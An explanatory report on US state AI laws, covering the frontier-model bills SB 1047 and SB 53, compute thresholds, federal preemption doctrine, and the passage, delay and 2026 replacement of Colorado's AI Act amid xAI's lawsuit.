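# Why US state AI safety laws cover only the most powerful models, and how federal preemption shapes them

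## How states and Washington share power over AI, and what a narrow law is

In the United States, the federal government and the states can both regulate artificial intelligence. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, and states have begun passing their own laws. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more computing power than a limit set in the law. These laws bind only a handful of companies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three laws. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces the risk of catastrophe.

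### Most state AI laws regulate uses

State AI law as a whole is much wider than that. MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. Of the 144 new laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 put duties only on government bodies, and 27 put duties on no one, such as laws that set up study groups or allowed tests of driverless vehicles. The other 28 put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI, and most of those cover one trade or one use. MultiState.ai's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes a California law that requires food delivery platforms to let customers reach a person, and a Nevada law that bars public utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off service in an emergency. Only two of the year's laws, California's and New York's, dealt with the safety of frontier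 models.

Totals like these depend on what each counter treats as an AI bill. MultiState.ai includes task forces, budget items and facial recognition. The Center on Technology Policy at New York University counted 159 AI laws for the same year, according to its director's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America (2025), using the VAILL database, reported 219 signed bills out of 1,065. The content varies less than the totals. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that about 9 percent of the bills it followed became law, and that most of these concerned government use of AI or state investment.

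Legislators again regulated particular uses of AI in 2026. Brennen counted 109 AI laws by July 1 and found that companion chatbots drew the most activity, with more than 100 bills and 14 laws. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the California bills awaiting the governor's decision in September covered employers, advertisers, health-care providers and attorneys, among others. One would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing a worker.

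Technology companies object to the variety among state laws. Jones (2026), writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, warns that differing definitions and duties raise costs for firms that operate across state lines. A year earlier, the Consumer Federation of America had argued that counting introduced bills exaggerates the burden because most never pass. The complaint is weaker still for frontier models, because California, New York and Illinois use the same scope, definitions and core duties. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks these states coordinated on purpose.

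### Three senses of "narrow"

A law can be narrow in whom it binds, which harms it covers, or which duties it imposes. These vary independently, so a law that binds very few companies may still require a great deal of them.

Two statutes show how much state AI laws can differ in scope. The broad one is Colorado's AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). Colorado has since cut it back, but the table gives the original version. The frontier law is California's SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, contains its full text.

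| | Colorado's AI Act (2024 version) | California's SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Any business in the state that develops or uses an AI system that plays a substantial part in a "consequential decision" about a person | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties fall only on those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Which harms it covers | Discrimination in education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services | Catastrophic risk: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
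| Which duties it imposes | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; assess the system's impact every year; tell people when AI helps decide about them; explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state |

Colorado's law would have covered a landlord who screened tenants with purchased software, whereas SB 53 places no duties on that landlord, however powerful the model behind the software. Under Colorado's law, a business with fewer than fifty employees could, on certain conditions, skip the annual assessment and the risk-management program, but it still had a duty of reasonable care. The law was broad mainly in whom it bound. It addressed one kind of harm, and Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) calls the scope of its standards "still fairly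 narrow" because the law is limited to industries that governments already regulate heavily.

Legislators can limit whom an AI law covers by model, by use or by company. Colorado limited its law by use. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, argues for choosing by company because criteria based on the models, such as computing power, may quickly go out of date. SB 53 combines a test of the model with a test of the company's revenue.

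The state frontier bills cover much the same harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares six of them and finds that all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the model itself. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which no state frontier bill does.

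The duties have changed most over time. An analysis by the California Assembly described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Both bills started from the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so "narrower" seems to describe the duties more than the choice of models. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper describes legislators in New York and Michigan making the same shift as California, from liability toward transparency.

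### How the laws measure a model

State frontier laws identify a model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* likens this to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOPS stands for operations per second and describes a chip's speed.

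For most large language models, a simple approximation gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words that make up the training text. The 6 reflects the work for each parameter on each token. The computer needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change in light of the error. (Some models activate only part of their parameters for any one token, and then only the active ones count.)

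Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is just over the usual limit. With 30 trillion tokens, the same model would take 9 × 10^25 operations and fall below it. But SB 53 also counts the computing a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 2 × 10^25 operations of that work would put the smaller run over the limit.

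Few models are known to have crossed the 10^26 threshold. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, found three above it as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number may well be higher, since outsiders have to estimate the compute of any model whose developer does not publish it.

The 10^26 threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and which told developers to report to the federal government on models above that size. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to Center Forward. CSIS says the order's threshold is still the reference point for most state bills, and SB 53 even repeats its phrase "integer or floating-point operations". European negotiators, who were working on the EU's AI Act at about the same time, set the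 threshold for their strictest duties ten times lower, at 10^25. Both thresholds measure a model's size, and experts dispute how closely size corresponds to danger.

### How federal law can displace state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. Lawyers call this displacement preemption, and they distinguish three forms of it.

In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that federal law displaces state law, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating airline fares, routes and services. In field preemption, courts conclude that federal law occupies a whole subject, so states cannot add even rules that agree with the federal ones. The Supreme Court has treated the radiation safety of nuclear plants this way. Conflict preemption displaces only state rules that clash with federal ones, either because nobody could obey both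 or because the state rule obstructs the federal rule's purpose. In 2000, the Supreme Court ruled against a driver who had sued Honda under local law over a car without an airbag. It held that the suit obstructed federal policy because regulators had deliberately left carmakers a choice of restraints.

All three forms of preemption require a federal law. Congress has no statute on frontier models, so courts have little basis for finding that a state law conflicts with federal law or regulates a field that federal law occupies. An executive order cannot by itself nullify a state statute. California nonetheless planned for preemption when it wrote SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. The act also preempts any rule that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

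Even where Congress has not acted, courts can strike down a state law under a separate doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause, if the law discriminates against businesses from other states or burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the public. Opponents of state AI laws invoke this doctrine because developers usually sell the same model across the country.

If Congress legislates, the effect on state laws will depend largely on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, like the federal minimum wage, while a ceiling forbids states to be stricter. Suppose Congress required every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework but did not require an outside audit. Illinois, which does require one, could keep its audit rule under a floor but would lose it under a ceiling. A moratorium, which bans states from making or enforcing AI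 laws for a set number of years, can remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

### Five possible reasons for narrow laws

Five explanations for why the frontier laws came out as they did are plausible, and more than one could be true. An explanation of why the laws cover few companies may not explain why the duties they impose are light.

1. The largest models may carry the gravest risks. This is close to the official reason. The California legislature declared in SB 53 that it wanted to address serious harms from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It conceded in the same findings that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that new legislation may then be necessary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study on which the legislature drew, likewise concentrates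 on frontier models, though it endorses no particular bill.

2. Industry may have lobbied the stronger provisions away. CSIS observes that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Mandatory outside evaluations dropped out of both the California and the New York bills amid industry opposition. But Illinois kept its audit requirement, so the opposition did not win everywhere.

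3. Governors may have stopped anything broader. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and in Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill against algorithmic discrimination that resembled Colorado's law. The threat of a veto can also lead legislators to trim a bill before it reaches the governor, an effect that is much harder to observe than a veto.

4. States may have feared preemption. Dunne credits President Trump's executive order of December 2025 with rolling back or narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. Brennen is more cautious. Only 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 2026, against 39 at the same point a year before, but he finds no clear pattern by party or by the federal broadband money a state stood to lose. Timing also limits this explanation. Texas legislators had stripped most private-sector duties from their main AI bill, and California had enacted SB 53, before the order existed,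 although Congress had by then debated a moratorium. And six months after the president's warning, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported, states were regulating AI more and not less.

5. States may lack the expertise for anything more ambitious. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state level AI bills* suggests that older, poorer and Republican-leaning states propose little AI legislation either because they oppose it or because they lack the capacity. That bears more on which states act than on what they enact. SB 53 offers a better clue. It directs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and to prefer tests that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. A compute limit and a duty to publish demand far less of a state agency than judging for itself whether a model is safe.

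## California's SB 1047: a narrow target, heavy duties and a veto in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Like SB 53 a year later, the bill would have applied to very few companies, but it would have required far more of them than SB 53 does.

### Which models the bill covered

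The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the full set of duties.

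The dollar limits would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost just over $100 million and the price then halved, the same training run would cost about $50 million and escape the bill. A developer would then need roughly 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have lowered the dollar limits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, acknowledged that lawmakers might have to revisit the cost limit for this reason. The committee also estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing needed to qualify, which would mean that the bill covered no existing model.

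### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to publish the framework, with redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety.

Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm. As in other state frontier bills, these harms included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. A harm counted as critical only if it caused mass casualties or, for the crimes and for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, at least $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or even use it internally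 for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. This ban went well beyond a transparency requirement, because full disclosure did not exempt a company from it.

Once the model was in use, the bill would have required a senior executive to sign a yearly statement of compliance and the company to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. From 2026, the company would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

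The bill would also have imposed duties on operators of large computing clusters, even if they trained no models themselves. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to cut the customer off. The bill defined a cluster as one capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

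The attorney general could sue for violations. If a violation caused injury, death, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million in training compute costs, the maximum would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Courts could also award damages and order a company to stop the violation. They would consider the quality of a developer's safety framework, and how it compared with competitors' frameworks, when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

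### How amendments changed the bill

Wiener's original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar limit. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could match their performance, so it would have covered more models as developers learned to get the same results with less computing. Critics feared that it would eventually cover small companies. Wiener dropped the performance test and added the $100 million limit in June, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes. Some supporters of regulation thought this weakened the bill and would make it outdated sooner.

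Some amendments made the bill stricter. An early version let developers avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could know this about a model that did not yet exist. The Assembly privacy committee agreed but, contrary to the Chamber's wishes, removed the exemption, so that every developer of a covered model would owe the full duties. It also made outside audits mandatory.

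The largest concessions came in August. Anthropic (2024), the developer of the Claude models, had written to the Assembly in July that it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted the state to require a safety framework without dictating its contents, and to hold a company liable if a poor framework led to a catastrophe. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, an account by one of the bill's co-sponsors, shows that Wiener adopted much of what Anthropic had requested.

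| Provision | As introduced, February 2024 | As passed, August 2024 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Industry groups |
| Fine-tuned models | Any modified copy stayed a derivative of the original | A new developer takes over at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Open-source developers; Anthropic, for the dollar limit |
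| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives in a person's custody | Only training, and copies the developer controls | Open-source developers; the Chamber of Commerce |
| False certification | Perjury, a crime | No new criminal liability | Anthropic; startup investors |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency under a new nine-member board | Anthropic, among others |
| Audits | By outsiders "as appropriate" | Independent, every year from 2026 | Assembly privacy committee |

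The perjury clause prompted the most alarming claims about the bill. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* counters that perjury in California requires a statement the speaker knows to be false, but Wiener removed the clause anyway.

Despite Anthropic's objections, the amended bill kept the checks on cloud customers and the 72-hour deadline, which the company had wanted to extend to 15 days. In a second letter, sent to Newsom in August, Anthropic (2024) placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and its own proposal. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but said it was not certain.

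### Who was for it and who was against

The bill divided people who usually agree. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Meta and prominent AI researchers among the bill's opponents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and most technology trade associations also campaigned against it. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked the governor, a fellow Democrat, to veto it.

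The bill's supporters included its three co-sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice), the state council of the Service Employees International Union, and some small AI companies and research groups. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, wrote that California should "probably pass" the bill, according to iSideWith. Among academics, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, supported it, while the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it.

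Opponents objected for different reasons. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that weapons risks are a matter of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states should keep to subjects such as hiring bias and deepfakes. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company had not criticized any of the bill's provisions. That was largely fair, but OpenAI's argument was about who should regulate, which does not depend on the details of the bill. Anthropic gave a better answer than Wiener, agreeing that the federal government might be the best place for such rules in theory but doubting that Congress would act in time.

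Other opponents doubted the danger. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), signed by eight trade and policy groups, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. Wiener told KQED that people already try to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether large models would make this easier. The absence of past catastrophes was also weak evidence, since the bill dealt with models bigger than any that existed. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (2024), raised a more careful doubt. She argued that researchers did not yet have standardized tests for whether a model might cause a critical harm, so the bill made companies liable under a standard that nobody knew how to apply.

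NetChoice also argued in its letter that the law should punish those who misuse a model and not its makers. Anthropic had already responded to this argument in its July letter. It said a court would rightly not blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI system to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to try.

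### Open-weight models and the "kill switch"

The hardest dispute was over liability for modified open-weight models. Lofgren expected original developers to stop releasing models openly if they were liable for what others did with them. She also warned that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

Wiener's main answer to worries about small companies was that the duties fell only on developers with a great deal of money. A startup would be exempt if it spent less than $100 million on training its own model and less than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's covered model. These thresholds spared most startups, but they do not fully address Lofgren's point. She wrote that small companies had access to advanced models because bigger companies gave them away. A rule that binds only the bigger companies can still hurt startups if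 those companies respond by no longer giving their models away.

The amendments largely settled the kill switch issue. The final bill's shutdown requirement covered only training and copies the developer controlled, so it did not apply to a model running on someone else's computer. The Assembly committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

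Liability was harder to fix. Before releasing a model, a developer still had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause a critical harm. The committee doubted whether a developer could answer for other people's fine-tuning. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that fine-tuned models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior with about one 65-millionth as much data as the original training used. Because the fine-tuning threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, the original developer remained responsible for any fine-tuning far below that level.

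The August amendments softened this in two ways. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not occur. They would also be liable only if their model had caused or materially enabled the harm, so a developer would not be liable if an attacker could have caused the same harm just as easily without the model.

The final wording may even have gone further than the sponsors meant. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy altered for a few thousand dollars was neither a covered model nor a derivative, although inexpensive fine-tuning is an obvious way to remove safeguards. This gap was probably a drafting error, because Calvin presents the $10 million limit as protection for the person doing the fine-tuning and does not mention relief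 for the original developer. Developers could not have relied on the gap, because their safety frameworks still had to address later modifications.

After the amendments, the two sides still disagreed about models that could help someone kill many people and whose safeguards anyone could cheaply remove once the weights were public. The bill would probably have forbidden companies from releasing such models, which supporters regarded as its purpose. Lofgren allowed that the risks of some open models might justify this precaution, but she saw no evidence yet that they did. She pointed to a federal report from July 2024 that advised the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them.

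### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's design but accepted much of its supporters' case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted. He therefore did not adopt OpenAI's view that regulation of frontier models should be left to the federal government.

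Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

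These objections support different changes to the bill. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the state needs a broader law. Broadening the bill to that extent would have required new legislation, because the agency could lower the compute threshold but not the $100 million limit. Yet a gap in coverage is a reason to add models, and hardly a reason to leave the largest ones unregulated. The complaint about basic functions supports a lighter law, at least for everyday uses. A law that met both objections would classify AI systems by what they do, as Colorado's did. It would cover a small model that screens patients but not a large one that summarizes email.

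Such a law would fit poorly with the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a person who wants help with a weapon would not register that as a high-risk use. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, objected that if developers build a system unsafely, nobody can enforce limits on its use afterward, either on the users or on the system itself. Newsom did not answer this objection in his message. He promised "severe consequences for bad actors", but these would come after the harm.

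Newsom's decisions before and after the veto suggest that he objected more to SB 1047's duties than to its scope. In the month before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, so he was already regulating AI by use. After the veto, he convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), and in 2025 he signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, SB 53 selects models by size and ignores how they are used, which were the two faults he had found in the earlier bill's scope. But it drops the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the annual audits and the checks on cloud customers.

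The bill's heavy duties, then, probably troubled Newsom more than its narrow target. He may also have changed his mind about thresholds after the experts reported. He was more consistent about the need for evidence, because a law that makes developers publish their safety practices and report incidents produces some of the information he thought the state lacked in 2024.

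## Colorado's AI Act: a broad law and how it was cut back

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. Four months later, Newsom faulted SB 1047 for ignoring how people use AI systems, but Colorado's Act focused almost entirely on use. Its main duties depended on the decision an AI system influenced, so the Act could cover a simple scoring formula but did not cover a frontier model that wrote advertising copy. The state never enforced the Act, and the legislature replaced it two years after Polis signed it.

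### What the 2024 Act required

The Act called an AI system "high-risk" if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. The Colorado General Assembly defined a substantial factor as any AI output that assisted in the decision and could change the result, so a company could not avoid the Act simply by having a person make the final decision. Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* (2024) points out that a system could be high-risk regardless of how many people it affected.

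A Denver company with 300 employees might buy software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and interview only those who score above 70. A manager makes every hire, but the software is still high-risk, because a score of 65 ends an application.

The Act treated the software vendor as a developer and the employer as a deployer. Both owed applicants a duty of reasonable care to protect them from "algorithmic discrimination", which meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits. Suppose half the men who apply score above 70 but only 30 percent of the women do. Because the definition included impact, this gap could be unlawful if the employer cannot show that the score relates to the job, even if nobody intended the gap and the software never sees an applicant's sex.

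The law divided the remaining duties according to what each company was likely to know. The vendor had to tell the employer what kinds of data it had trained the tool on, how it had tested for bias and what limitations it knew of. But only the employer knew who had applied and what cutoff score it had set, and a tool that treats men and women alike at a cutoff of 40 may not do so at 70. So the employer had to carry out the yearly assessment and notify applicants. Rejected applicants could correct wrong data and appeal, and a person had to review the appeal where technically feasible. A company that discovered the tool had discriminated had 90 days to inform the attorney general.

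Enforcement was milder than this list suggests. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it. A company that met the Act's specific requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care. It also had a defense if it found and fixed its own violation while following a recognized risk-management standard. Otherwise, it faced a penalty of $20,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

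### Two years of delay

Polis wrote to legislators that he was signing the Act with reservations and urged them to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to the National Law Review. Critics had about twenty months between the signing and that date to change it.

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, was among the first to try to narrow the Act. In December 2024, it proposed that a system should count as high-risk only if someone had specifically designed or modified it to make consequential decisions. This would have removed the "substantial factor" test from the definition. The Denver employer's software might then have fallen outside the Act, because it only scores applicants and a manager makes the decision.

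Legislators could not agree on amendments in their 2025 regular session. In a special session that summer, they considered four competing proposals, as Reed Smith's *Colorado AI Act Delayed* (2025) recounts, but agreed only to postpone the Act to June 30, 2026. Polis convened a working group in the fall. In March 2026 he released a framework that dropped the bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and relied on notices to consumers. His office said both industry and consumer advocates supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

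### The xAI lawsuit and the Justice Department

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado in federal court on April 9, 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists its four grounds: free speech, the dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. The company's free-speech argument was that the Act would force developers to rework what their models produce to match the state's views.

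Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on xAI's side. This was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which had called for a task force to bring such cases. The department argued that the Act violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The exemption was narrower than the department implied. It covered AI used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

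The department did not mention preemption in its announcement, and Congress had passed no AI statute that could have preempted Colorado's law. The department's equal-protection argument would be hard to use against a law like SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex. xAI's free-speech and Commerce Clause arguments could more plausibly apply to frontier laws, but no court has yet ruled on them in this case.

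The lawsuit led to a pause, which Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, requested jointly with xAI and the Justice Department. He told the court that he would write no rules until the legislative session ended and enforce nothing until the rules were finished, as quoted in StateScoop (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated April 27, barred him from ever investigating or penalizing certain violations of the Act or of any replacement passed that session. The order covers violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction or within 14 days after that ruling. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) correctly describes this as an order blocking the state, but the magistrate judge was granting a request that the state had joined, and he did not consider whether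 the Act was constitutional.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. Compliance Hub's *Colorado SB189 Passed* (2026) gives the votes as 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

The effort to cut back the Act began before the lawsuit. Governor Polis and the industry had been asking for a lighter law since 2024. Polis published his framework before xAI sued and convened the working group before the president signed his order. The June 30 deadline would have forced a decision anyway. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original Act, told Bloomberg Government that a late bill was "par for the course" on so complex a topic. Federal pressure may still have strengthened the side that wanted a lighter law.

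### What the new law keeps and drops

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers "automated decision-making technology" that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The Denver employer's software would still be covered, because its scores determine who gets an interview.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | No such duty; existing civil rights law still applies |
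| Risk program and yearly impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Notice before the decision | Given directly to the applicant where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After a rejection | Reasons, data correction and an appeal | An explanation of the tool's role within 30 days; data correction and human review on request |
| Limit on human review | "If technically feasible" | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
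| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Exempt from some duties, on conditions | No exemption based on size |
| Correcting violations | A defense for companies that find and fix their own | Usually 60 days to fix a violation after a warning, until 2030 |

The employer is still liable if its hiring discriminates, but it no longer has to check whether it does. An applicant who receives an explanation learns about her own rejection but not that women in general score lower, and without the annual assessment the employer may not know this either. The explanation should at least be specific, because under the draft rules summarized in MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, a company could not simply cite "internal policies".

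The new law also places a lighter burden on vendors. They must still document their products, but in a discrimination case they share fault with the employer only for uses they intended, marketed or contracted for. The law doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots that nobody markets or configures for consequential decisions and whose terms of use forbid using them that way. This exempts most frontier developers unless they sell their models for purposes such as hiring.

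*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticizes the amended law for exempting many industries and not letting individuals sue. The 2024 Act did not let them sue either, so the attorney general remains the only enforcer. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one additional employee's time.

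### What is in force now

In early December 2026, Colorado is enforcing neither law. SB 26-189 does not repeal the 2024 Act until January 1, 2027, so on a literal reading the Act's duties have applied since June 30, although Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) concluded that the Act would never take effect. The duties have had no practical effect, because only the attorney general can enforce them and the court order forbids it.

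The new duties apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027, but enforcement may start later because the court order also covers the replacement law. The order gives xAI 28 days after the final rules to request an injunction. If the attorney general adopted the rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17. If the court then ruled on March 1, the state could act only on violations after March 15. The delay protects every company, because the order bars the attorney general from starting any enforcement. The replacement law removed both provisions the Justice Department had attacked, the duty to prevent unintended disparities and the diversity exemption, so xAI may have to change its case.

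Business groups are still asking for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw noted that this promise would not bind it later.

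### Texas, Virginia and Connecticut

Texas narrowed its bill before passing it. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709 in December 2024 with a duty of care and impact assessments much like Colorado's. In March 2025 he replaced it with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June. HB 149 applies to almost anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state, but for private companies it mainly bans building or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms, such as suicide, crime or unlawful discrimination. Unequal results alone do not prove intent. If the Denver employer moved to Dallas, HB 149 would not require it to test its software for bias or to tell applicants about it.

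Virginia's HB 2094 was narrower than Colorado's Act because it covered an AI system only if its output was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Youngkin, a Republican, still vetoed it in March 2025, arguing that it would reduce jobs and investment in the state, burden small firms and startups most, and add little to existing discrimination law. A similar bill in Connecticut had failed in 2024 after the state's Democratic governor threatened a veto, according to IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act*. Together with Polis's reservations, these cases suggest that governors of both parties worry about being among the first to regulate ordinary business use of AI. Many in the technology industry appealed to this worry when they warned, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports, that companies would avoid Colorado.

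### Did breadth defeat these bills?

Many people conclude from these cases that a broad law binds thousands of ordinary businesses, which then organize to defeat it. This is partly true. The groups that pressed for changes to Colorado's rules in October 2026 came from banking and other industries as well as technology, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. SB 1047 would have imposed no requirements on most of them.

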